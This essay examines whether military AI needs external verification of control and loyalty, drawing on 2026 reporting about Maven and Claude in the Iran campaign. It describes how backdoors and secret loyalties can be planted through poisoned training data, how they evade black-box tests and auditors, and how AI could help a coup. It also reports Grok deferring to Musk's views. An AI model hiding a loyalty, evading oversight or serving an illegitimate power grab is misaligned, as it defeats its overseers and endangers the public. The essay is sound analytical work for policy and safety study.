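# Is external verification necessary to assure the control and loyalty of military AI?

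## What control, loyalty and external verification mean for military AI

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in images, sort intelligence, plan operations and steer weapons. Much of it is now built with machine learning, which produces systems whose inner workings nobody can fully understand. A commander who relies on such a system needs good reason to believe that it will follow lawful orders and does not secretly serve anyone else. One proposed way to provide that assurance is external verification, a check by a party that does not answer to the people who build or command the system. Whether armed forces can do without it is disputed.

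### A language model at Central Command

The question arose in practice in 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. Planners at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon experiment in searching drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines sensor data, satellite imagery and reports on enemy troops, assesses the available assets and gives commanders options for a strike. Pentagon officials quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) counted about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, and said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

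For most of that year, Maven included Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Maven speeds up at least some steps of the targeting process, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) divides into six. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with a list of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to units.

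Accounts of Claude's role in Maven conflict. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other modules work together and gives no direct targeting recommendations. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* relays a Washington Post report whose sources said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since the Post's sentence is about Maven as a whole, which contains many models. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić* summarises, in Polish, a BBC account that falls somewhere between the two. In that account, imagery went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets, and the technology also helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

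In none of these accounts can Claude fire a weapon. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it had no connection to anything that could (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. But an officer who decides from a one-page report relies on what it includes, so a model that writes the report could mislead a headquarters by leaving out a line. The speed of targeting makes this risk worse. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Maven's capacity as around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. It also repeats the reporter Katrina Manson's description of an army targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the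 machine had flagged each target.

In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on their use. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* recounts the dispute. Palantir's chief technology officer says that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have replaced Anthropic's, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Even with new suppliers, staff officers still rely on a model that somebody else trained, and they still need a reason to trust it.

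### Why nobody can read a disposition off the weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Engineers start training with arbitrary weights, give the model a passage of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions, the model can write fluent text. People or other models then grade sample answers, and a similar procedure makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Nobody writes a rule into the weights that determines whom the model obeys. Any tendency to obey comes from the training examples and is spread across the weights.

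A programmer who distrusts a conventional fire-control program can search its code for the offending instruction, but an AI model's weights contain no such instruction to find. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a model's weights and code don't outwardly show whether it will escalate a conflict or follow a launch order that someone told it to refuse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that a human can read, but they have yet to produce findings that the whole field accepts.

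Watching the model's behaviour is more informative but still limited. Let *T* be the set of all inputs on which anyone has trained or tested a model. If two models, *f* and *g*, give the same answer to every input in *T* but different answers to some input outside it, no result on *T* can distinguish them, even though *f* may be loyal where *g* is not.

A backdoor exploits this gap. It is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, and an attacker can plant one by slipping a few doctored examples into the training data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe the standard kind as a fixed trigger with a fixed result, such as a code phrase that makes the model give false coordinates. They distinguish this from a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a specific principal (the person or body an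 agent acts for) while appearing to operate normally. The condition and the behaviour can then be much less narrowly defined, since the model may favour its hidden principal in situations the attacker never listed.

Ordinary testing is poor at detecting planted behaviour. If a tester draws *n* situations at random from those a system will meet in use, and the system fails in none of them, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For three thousand trials, that is one in a thousand. But this inference depends on the random draw, and an attacker picks a trigger because it will not turn up in one. If the trigger is a particular ten-digit number, a tester who tries a million different numbers has one chance in ten thousand of hitting it.

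What an auditor can do about this depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplies the usual terms. In a black-box audit, the auditor chooses inputs to the system and studies the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activity that each input produces, and the ability to retrain the model and see what emerges. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own evaluations. An auditor may have one kind of access without the others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, which is where a doctored example would be.

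That paper also defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about the audited system and that the system's answers reflect how it would behave in practice. This is true for the inputs the auditor tries. But Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors in particular.

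When a military buys a model, the model's "owner" is often two parties, the company that trained it and the force that commands it, and the force may have less access to the model than the company does. If the vendor keeps the weights to itself, the force, like a black-box auditor, can study only the model's inputs and outputs. With an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, the force can at least inspect its internals.

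### How control and loyalty come apart

Control is the ability of authorised people to direct, correct and stop a system, including when it is in action. Loyalty is a system's disposition to serve its rightful principal and no one else. The term refers here to behaviour, not feelings.

This idea of loyalty comes from the law of agency, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies to AI. Under that law, an agent has a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. Reiner (2020), in *AI loyalty*, proposed an early version for software, in which a system is loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible, and put users' interests first. That version has to be adapted for an army, where the user is usually not the principal. A lieutenant using the system acts for a state, through a chain of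 command that the law both creates and limits. A loyal logistics model would have to refuse to help him sell the battalion's fuel. The definition of loyalty therefore depends heavily on the word "rightful", and people who agree on everything technical may still disagree about who the rightful principal is.

Control and loyalty can each fail while the other holds. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a scenario in which an AI-enabled engagement system picks a lethal target because of faulty sensors, and the operator cannot override it in time. Control has failed, but loyalty is intact because the system is still pursuing the task its own side set, and nothing in the scenario suggests that it serves anyone else.

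In the reverse case, a model is controllable but loyal to the wrong party. A model that drafts a headquarters' daily intelligence brief might follow every instruction, accept every correction and halt when the duty officer tells it to, yet leave out reports that would embarrass a foreign government because someone at a contractor had trained it to favour that government. The officers could switch it off but would know of no reason to. Help Net Security gives a more violent example, in which a command system produces correct authentication logs, encrypted exchanges and confirmations from an ally while its internal process discounts the ally and moves towards a pre-emptive strike. In another form of misplaced loyalty, known as singular loyalty, AI systems openly obey a leader above law and institutions, so the obedience itself is the problem.

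Plain error belongs under neither heading. On the first day of the Iran campaign, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late September, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding on the attack. Judging by what is public, Minab was a failure of information and human checking. It matters here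 because harm caused by a disloyal system could look much the same to outsiders for some time afterwards.

### Five degrees of independence

People who call for an "independent" check can mean very different things. It is useful to sort checkers by how separate they are from those they check. Most of the examples come from American practice.

The checker closest to a military AI programme is another team in the same organisation. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has a Responsible AI Office to develop the department's processes for AI governance and assurance. Defense One reported that Maven was due to move into the Chief Digital and AI Office in April 2026, which would put the programme and this checker under the same chief.

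The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs a separate test office, is one step further removed from weapons developers. The director examines weapons for the Secretary of Defense and has no part in building them. But the director still works for the secretary, and the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025.

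A more independent checker belongs to another branch of government. The Government Accountability Office, for example, audits federal programmes for Congress, and no defence secretary can dismiss its head. It reviews major weapons purchases and reports to the legislators who control the budget.

A private body can be entirely outside government. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. But a firm that depends on defence contracts is not fully independent of government, even though it is legally private.

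The most external verifier is another state. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring their neutron signatures, according to Help Net Security. According to the same article, AI offers no comparable physical signal.

The first two of these checkers are internal under the definition of external verification given above, because both answer to the department that commands the system. Some of the disagreement over whether an army can verify itself is about whether a separate test office is independent enough.

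A verifier's distance from a model's owner does not determine how much access it has to the model. The Responsible AI Office could in principle examine a model's weights and logs, whereas Airwars worked from the effects of strikes. So did the UN-backed mission that investigated Minab, which was well outside the Pentagon and reported on two strikes. Checks of that kind can establish that something went wrong, but they are poorly suited to showing whether a model was loyal.

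### The audiences of assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, held by a stated audience, that a system has a property. Official usage is looser. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House issued in June 2026, describes assurance as making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and consistent with law and policy, as quoted by War on the Rocks. This description explicitly includes control, but it covers loyalty only through the reference to law, if at all. The quoted wording also does not specify who should have the confidence, and different audiences want different things.

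A commander wants to know that the system will work tonight and will stop when told, and may be content with a classified test report from a colleague. A head of state wants the system to obey the whole chain of command, up to the top. The legislature also wants to know what the system would do if the head of state gave an unlawful order. Suppose the armed forces demonstrate that every drone in the capital's garrison obeys the president within a second. The president then has excellent assurance of control, but a legislator who fears a coup will find the demonstration less comforting the more convincing it is, because that obedience is what she fears. Evidence that the drones refuse certain orders would reassure her, though the president may well regard such refusals as a defect.

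The public has the same interest as the legislature but far less access, because it cannot read classified results. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, warns that without oversight and safeguards military AI could endanger civil liberties as well as lives. Allies also have a stake because some of them share intelligence with Washington through Maven, according to TVN24, and so depend on models they did not choose. A rival state wants to know that no machine will start a war on its own. It will discount almost anything the machine's owner tells it, and the owner will hesitate to show it anything that exposes a weakness.

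Whether a system "has been assured" therefore depends on who needs the assurance. A check that is enough for the commander may be useless to the rival, and perhaps no single check could serve all six parties.

### The argument for an outsider

External verification is necessary if there can be no assurance without it, and sufficient if an outside check is enough to provide assurance. It could be necessary without being sufficient, because an outside inspector may look hard and still miss a backdoor. Evidence that auditors sometimes fail therefore counts against sufficiency, but not by itself against necessity. Assurance is also weaker than a guarantee, which would exclude failure. Armies have no such guarantee for their human officers either, so the lack of one for AI proves little.

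The argument that outside verification is necessary can then take the following form, where "owner" means whoever builds or commands the system:

1. A disloyal system can pass its owner's tests.
2. Owners have reasons not to look for disloyalty, or not to tell others what they find.
3. No built-in feature certifies itself.
4. Therefore, assurance of a system's control and loyalty needs a check by an outsider.

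Premise 1 requires only that a disloyal system could produce a clean result, not that disloyal systems are common. The models *f* and *g* above illustrate this possibility, and Help Net Security compares the danger to malware that detects a test environment and stays dormant until it reaches a real target.

Premise 2 concerns people and institutions. War on the Rocks reports that the June memorandum calls for deploying new models within about a month, and an office working to that deadline has a reason to keep its tests short. A ministry that finds a flaw in a deployed system has a reason to hide it from the country's enemies, and the same secrecy will hide it from parliament.

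Premise 3 is about design features, such as a lock that requires two officers' codes before a weapon will fire, or a refusal that developers trained into a model. Someone has to confirm that the lock is still there and works. A status light on the lock cannot confirm this, because anyone who tampered with the lock could have tampered with the light too.

Together, the premises are meant to rule out the owner's tests, the owner's word and the machine's own construction as sources of assurance. The conclusion follows only if an outsider is the only other source and can supply what these three lack. An outsider might supply discovery, by finding what the owner missed or avoided. It might also supply credibility, by reporting just what the owner would have reported but giving the audience better reason to believe it. For example, a legislature might accept a test result from its own auditor but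 doubt the same result from the ministry. Premise 1 makes discovery the pressing need, and an outsider meets it only with better methods or better access than the owner has. Credibility answers the second half of premise 2, and it depends on whom the audience trusts.

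## The case that outside verification is necessary

Much of the support for these three premises comes from people who worry about coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. These people also build and command military AI, so the report bears directly on whether they should be left to check it themselves.

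### Three risk factors and the military route

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Singular loyalty would let a leader do without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation he now needs. Exclusive access means that a handful of people control AI for weapons design, strategy and hacking that is far stronger than anyone else's. These factors reinforce one another. For example, an executive whose AI workforce obeys only him can order it to build a secret loyalty into whatever it designs next.

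Military AI could then serve a coup in several ways. An army might field robots whose command structure gives too much weight to one person. In the report's example, a president insists that the robots must obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president, and nobody settles which comes first. The robots might also answer secretly to someone outside the chain of command, or a plotter with superior cyber tools might hack robots that were sound when the army bought them. These routes assume that the armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. A coup would not depend on that if an official or a company used automated factories to build a private force quickly and in secret.

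A small part of an army can be enough to carry out a coup. According to the report, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Four arguments for an outside check come from this account and related writing. A fifth, based on military secrecy, does not depend on the risk of a coup. The arguments call for different outsiders to do the checking, and some depend much more than others on future progress in AI.

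### Concealment

Armed forces already test what they buy, often because of painful experience. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recalls that a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let a Scud through in 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers, and that Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Decades of investment in testing followed, and it worked reasonably well for conventional software, whose rules engineers can trace. Besides, a faulty clock runs wrong whether or not anyone is testing it. The argument from concealment is that a disloyal model differs from a faulty clock in this respect:

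1. Training can give a model a disposition to serve a hidden principal that affects its behaviour only under certain conditions.
2. An acceptance test samples the model's behaviour under conditions that the testers create.
3. Whoever plants the loyalty can arrange for the model to behave well under those conditions.
4. A secretly loyal model will therefore pass, just as an honest one does, and the pass gives no reason to believe that the model is honest.

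Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the third step. Suppose an officer thinks that one model in a hundred has a secret loyalty. Honest models always pass her tests, and the tests expose a fraction *d* of the disloyal ones. After a pass, the probability that the model is disloyal is 0.01(1 − *d*) / [0.01(1 − *d*) + 0.99]. If *d* is 0.9, the probability falls to about one in a thousand, so the test was worth running. If *d* is 0.1, it falls only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If *d* is zero, she has learned nothing about loyalty, however many trials she ran. People who make this argument claim that *d* is close to zero for ordinary acceptance tests. Experiments such as Lamerton and Roger's test that claim.

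How capable a model must be to hide a secret loyalty from testers depends on the kind of loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a research paper summary posted on the forum LessWrong, sorts these loyalties by how freely the model chooses its actions and by how broadly the loyalty activates, from a single password to a constant watch for opportunities. A model with a narrow trigger can pass a test without any intelligence, since the testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A model that watches for opportunities has to distinguish tests from real use so that it can behave well during tests and badly in real use.

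IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a policy institute report, makes a similar distinction. It treats simple backdoors as already feasible and describes a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. But according to the report, current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a hidden principal across many situations, though they might gain these soon.

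Because a planted loyalty can be concealed, checkers need better methods and deeper access, but this alone is only an indirect argument for using an outsider. A military laboratory with the weights, the training data and enough time might find it as well as anyone. But a force that buys a closed model has none of these. Davidson and colleagues warn that a company far ahead of its rivals might become the only organisation with the expertise to vet its own AI. So the checker must at least be independent of the vendor, though it could still work for the defence ministry.

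### Conflict of interest

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in *Conflict of Interest*, an article for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), that the American executive branch lacks a motive to look for AI models that favour the executive. They concede that it has every reason to look for models that favour a company or a foreign power, and that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can and should test for that. But according to the article, every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, and their evaluations are classified. If a model favoured the president, nobody would have both the responsibility to find out and a motive to do so.

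The executive also has the means to get such a model. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for AI chips, and the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases. An official might never need to ask for a biased model, because a firm that wants quick approval can guess what its evaluator would like. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of the article, adds that an evaluator with enough access to verify a model could also use that access to shape it.

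Their precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation. Lower courts found this probably was unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding the merits. The episode shows how a government can pressure an intermediary. It is weaker evidence that a government would ask for a planted loyalty, and the authors give no example of a government doing so.

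A model can also come to favour a powerful person without anyone plotting it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins.

Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the most likely source of secret loyalties, because they have so much power over how their firms train models. A footnote in their report also gives a reason to distrust private loyalty tests. They think armies are more likely to deploy machines that nobody trained with coups in mind than machines trained to take part in one. A plotter might then not know which machines would follow him, and a coup would be much less risky if he could find out in advance. A commander who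 tests his own drones for obedience in a constitutional crisis, and keeps the results to himself, has the information a plotter needs.

How independent the verifier must be therefore depends on who might misuse the system. A competent defence ministry may be enough to guard against a company executive, because it does not want to arm him. A test office that reports to the defence secretary could deter a general from tampering with his own command's systems. But that office is little use against a president, because the secretary answers to the president, so the verifier needs to be outside the executive branch. One version of the FAI article suggests the Government Accountability Office or a new body with similar protection, and the other suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a former agency of Congress. Even a congressional body may not be independent enough if the president's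 party controls Congress, which is presumably why Davidson and colleagues want information to reach legislators from every major party.

Very little of this argument depends on future AI. The FAI paper points out that officials already use commercial models for research and memos, where even a small bias in which options appear first could matter. The incentives are the same for models that write memos and models that fly drones.

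### Inheritance

A military buyer examines a finished product, and by then it may be too late to catch a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which one could enter much earlier. An AI company uses its models to do more and more of the work of building the next ones, until the models do nearly all of it. The chief executive then tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to the successors it designs. Defence contractors build weapons with the resulting models and supply them to the army, and only the chief executive knows about the loyalty.

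The supply chain for the last stage already exists. Help Net Security reports that Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. A secretly loyal model that helps design a weapon could pass its loyalty on directly. If inspectors will examine the weapon more closely than the model, the model could instead leave subtle bugs in the weapon's software for its principal to exploit.

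Creating the first secretly loyal model is the hardest step. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work. Other models might also detect the attempt and oppose it. Automating the work makes it easier to hide, because it removes the coworkers who would have noticed something odd and perhaps reported it. Once one generation of models is secretly loyal, those models can help make the next generation loyal too.

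Outside verifiers need access to the developer's work long before the armed forces sign a contract. A test office that first examines the weapon at delivery could be fully independent and still be years too late. Auditors also need to scrutinise their own tools, because if they use AI from the company under examination, it may share the loyalty they are looking for. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a finding that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model for harmful content, with so little loss of robustness that the backdoor could escape red-teaming. The paper therefore recommends that governments obtain evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. Even an inspector from another state would lack this kind of independence if they relied on the suspect company's model.

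Inheritance depends most on future AI capabilities. AI must be able to do most AI research without people and preserve a complicated disposition through each round of training. Some of that automation is under way, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that frontier models increasingly automate the development of their successors. But as long as people understand and review the work, a loyalty still has to escape their notice.

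### The lost human check

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why coups depend on what soldiers expect one another to do. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, so each wants to be on the winning side and judges which side that is by what he thinks the others will do. A plotter therefore captures the radio station and announces that the generals are with him. Or he gathers the senior commanders and declares that they have all agreed, which starts to become true if nobody objects.

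Expectations of this kind also protect an established democracy. Davidson says American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their fellow soldiers to be too. A president would therefore find it very hard to get their help in seizing power.

The argument for verification is that replacing soldiers with machines removes a check on the people in command. A soldier can refuse an order when he sees whom he is supposed to shoot. A machine's response depends on training that ended earlier, and thousands of copies of one model are likely to respond alike. Davidson says that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. Nobody had to organise the check that soldiers provided, but to replace it, someone has to find out beforehand what the machines would do. That should not be left to the people in command,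 because the check existed to restrain them.

Davidson argues that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of the machines to be secretly loyal, provided that the other 90 per cent do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Their inaction would let the coup succeed, even though doing nothing sounds like a cautious setting for a weapon when its operators disagree about the law. This makes inspection harder, because an inspector would have to check how the whole force behaves together, as well as whether each system obeys an illegal order.

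Human refusal has never been a dependable check everywhere. The report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and presumably enough soldiers obeyed or stood aside in each. Developers may also be able to train machines to refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, compares the model to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It says the model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). But a published intention is not evidence of what a particular drone will do under pressure.

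Here the checker has to belong at least to another branch of government, because legislators and the public need the assurance and a head of state may not want machines that can refuse his orders. The argument assumes drones or robots good enough to replace soldiers in significant numbers, but they don't have to be smarter than people.

### Secrecy and the missing critics

Military secrecy is a reason to want outside verification, even apart from the risk of a coup. Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at West Point, begins *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* with how civilians discover that an AI system has gone wrong. Judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, people sue when hiring software discriminates, and firms that rush out poor tools lose money and reputation. In effect, many people check these systems, mostly for their own reasons, without a government having to appoint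 them.

Military AI mostly escapes outside scrutiny. Classification keeps the data from outsiders who might evaluate it. If somebody sues, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence on security grounds, and courts tend to defer to the executive's assessments. Taxpayers pay for a failed system, and civilians near the target suffer from a bad strike. Even insiders may not recognise an error, since battlefield reports are incomplete and people tend to see what they expect. Military researchers cited by Sullivan found that misidentification lay behind about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012. Haste makes this worse. In its AI Acceleration Strategy, which has classified annexes, the Pentagon directs its staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

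Other writers on national security describe the same difficulty. In *The Double Black Box*, a podcast about Ashley Deeks's book of that name, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) describe the AI system as a black box inside another black box, state secrecy. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that secrecy can make a policy worse by reducing the number of people who work on it. The Brennan Center's report on the military AI business finds that minimal transparency has shielded the technology from public scrutiny and legislative oversight.

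Sullivan wants stronger review before deployment and forms of oversight that can operate under secrecy. He doesn't say that the reviewers must come from outside the armed forces, but the argument supports that conclusion. Judges, plaintiffs and journalists are useful because they have no stake in the system's success, and a reviewer from the office that bought it lacks that independence. The best substitute would be someone with a security clearance who is employed outside the armed forces, such as an auditor who works for the legislature. A private body like Airwars is independent enough but cannot see the classified records.

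This argument does not depend on advances in AI, because secrecy already surrounds the systems now in use. But it applies better to error than to disloyalty. A force at war has good reason to notice when a system misses its targets, even without outside critics. It gets no such warning from a system that hits its targets while secretly favouring one master.

### What the coup report asks for

Davidson and colleagues recommend "alignment audits", which check whether a model has hidden objectives. They want auditors to have the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, the history of changes to that code, and logs of other relevant activity. Planting a sophisticated secret loyalty probably takes specific techniques, which could be much easier to spot in the code and data than in the finished model. A developer should also take a digital fingerprint of the weights after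 training and store it in several safe places, so that it can later be used to confirm that nobody has altered the model. A red team should try to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions to test whether the defences detect it.

The authors recommend that governments have technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and that both branches oversee powerful military research, even when the government runs the project. They also recommend that employees, officials, legislators and independent auditors have information about what AI systems can do, how people use them and what they were trained to do, and that whistleblowers have legal protection. The report also calls for rules against illegal orders and for several suppliers of military AI, measures that work partly by design.

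The report is more cautious about who should do the auditing than its scenarios might suggest. It says independent third parties should "ideally" conduct alignment audits, but if companies refuse to give outsiders full access, internal teams could examine the models in depth while external auditors work with less. The report therefore strongly supports outside verification without quite claiming that assurance is impossible otherwise. The FAI paper comes close to that claim, stating that independent auditing is necessary to make sure that government AI is loyal to the law and not to one executive actor.

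### Could a leader simply remove the check?

A president trying to seize power would probably remove an inspector. Davidson and colleagues accept "a real risk" that a powerful leader would remove many of the safeguards they propose. They reply that some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Other powerful actors may also resist losing their oversight, and cheap, well-justified checks are harder to attack. The FAI paper adds that once outside evaluation is normal, shutting evaluators out will attract attention.

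Recent events do not support the reply about terms of service. Sullivan recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because of the limits in its contract. American forces reportedly used Claude in Iran less than a day later, but by October, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon had dropped the company's products. Although the Pentagon could not change the terms, it could avoid them by changing suppliers. The history of executive coups also gives reason to doubt oversight by a legislature. Davidson's main example in the AXRP interview is Venezuela, and he describes how leaders in such cases fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nothing checks them. An auditor who answers to such a legislature would not be an independent check either.

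A better reply is that the check can help even if it would not survive a determined attack. Many people who might seize power are opportunists who would consider it only if they had an easy chance. An audit that keeps obedient machines out of the arsenal removes that chance before anyone has formed a plan. Leaders also do not know who will hold power after them, so even the powerful have a reason to want limits on everyone.

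If a president can dismiss the inspector, inspection may not be sufficient to prevent a coup, but this does not show that anyone could have assurance without it. The objection does affect the choice of inspector, because a defence secretary could halve the staff of the Pentagon's test office by his own decision, whereas a president needs Congress to weaken the Government Accountability Office.

### Does the scenario need AI that nobody has?

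The coup report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence. The report says that all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than the models of April 2025, and that singular and secret loyalties also require wide deployment in institutions such as the armed forces. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that armies do not need to reorganise their testing around AI that does not exist.

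Davidson and colleagues answer that safeguards must be ready by the time AI surpasses human experts, and that audit methods, legal powers and expert staff all take years to build. Many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would reach that point within five or ten years. Davidson and colleagues also expect the dangerous capabilities to arrive close together once AI can speed up its own development, which would leave little time to improvise.

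The sceptic has some support among people who take secret loyalties seriously. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong post, argues that three conditions must hold at once before such a loyalty could be both trainable and catastrophic. First, the attacker must be able to train it in. Second, the attacker would most likely need an automated AI researcher to do the work. Third, the loyalty would have to resist later training. The post also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than bad aims an AI has developed by accident, because the list of plausible principals is short enough to search and because different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so one company's model can help to check another's.

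The objection mainly weakens the arguments from inheritance and from the more sophisticated kind of concealment. It has much less force against the arguments from secrecy, conflict of interest and narrow triggers, which apply to models that armed forces could buy today. The sceptic's point about timing is also weaker than it was in 2025, now that Lamerton and Roger have deliberately built narrow secret loyalties into models and language models have helped to plan a war.

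Outside checks may also fail if the developer's AI is much more capable than the auditors' tools. Davidson and colleagues grant that detection will improve along with concealment, so the result depends on who has the better tools. In their most detailed scenario, set in 2030, the head of a centralised American AI project makes its systems secretly loyal to himself, and robots surround the White House on his orders. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of them, even though this is where an outside check is most needed. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single dominant project where possible, and giving auditors the latest detection research and access to the developer's own most powerful AI research tools. Without these, even independent auditors may be unable to tell whether a developer's models are loyal.

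## The case that a military can verify its own systems

Supporters of internal verification, like people who worry about coups, fear that someone with no right to command will end up directing the weapons. They think an outside inspector who can block a weapon would be such a person. The American government holds a version of this view based on elected leaders' authority over the armed forces, and the Chinese government holds one based on the Communist Party's claim to sole control of the army.

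### Unity of command

Unity of command is the old military principle that every force should answer to one responsible commander. In the United States the line of responsibility runs up through the defence secretary to an elected president. Applied to AI, the principle gives an argument against outside verifiers:

1. Control belongs to authorised people, and in a democracy their authority comes from elections and law.
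2. An outsider who can forbid the armed forces to use a system has power over military operations without that authority.
3. An outsider's veto therefore takes control away from the people who ought to have it, however honest and competent the outsider is.
4. Offices inside the hierarchy can carry out the same checks without weakening it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) relies on similar reasoning. It traces public trust in the military to an unbroken chain of command that begins with "our democratic process". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in that chain rather than with external regulators.

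Suppose an outside board certifies the software in a fleet of drones, then withdraws the certificate during a war because it has found behaviour it cannot explain. If the certificate is binding, the commander has to ground the fleet, and unelected people have changed the course of a battle. The board may be right about the software, but if it is wrong, voters cannot remove its members and officers cannot overrule them in time.

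This is a good argument against a veto, but not against an inspector who can only look and report. The Government Accountability Office, for example, can publish an embarrassing finding about a weapon but cannot take it out of service. Step 4 also assumes that insiders would carry out the same checks, which is false if the argument from conflict of interest is correct.

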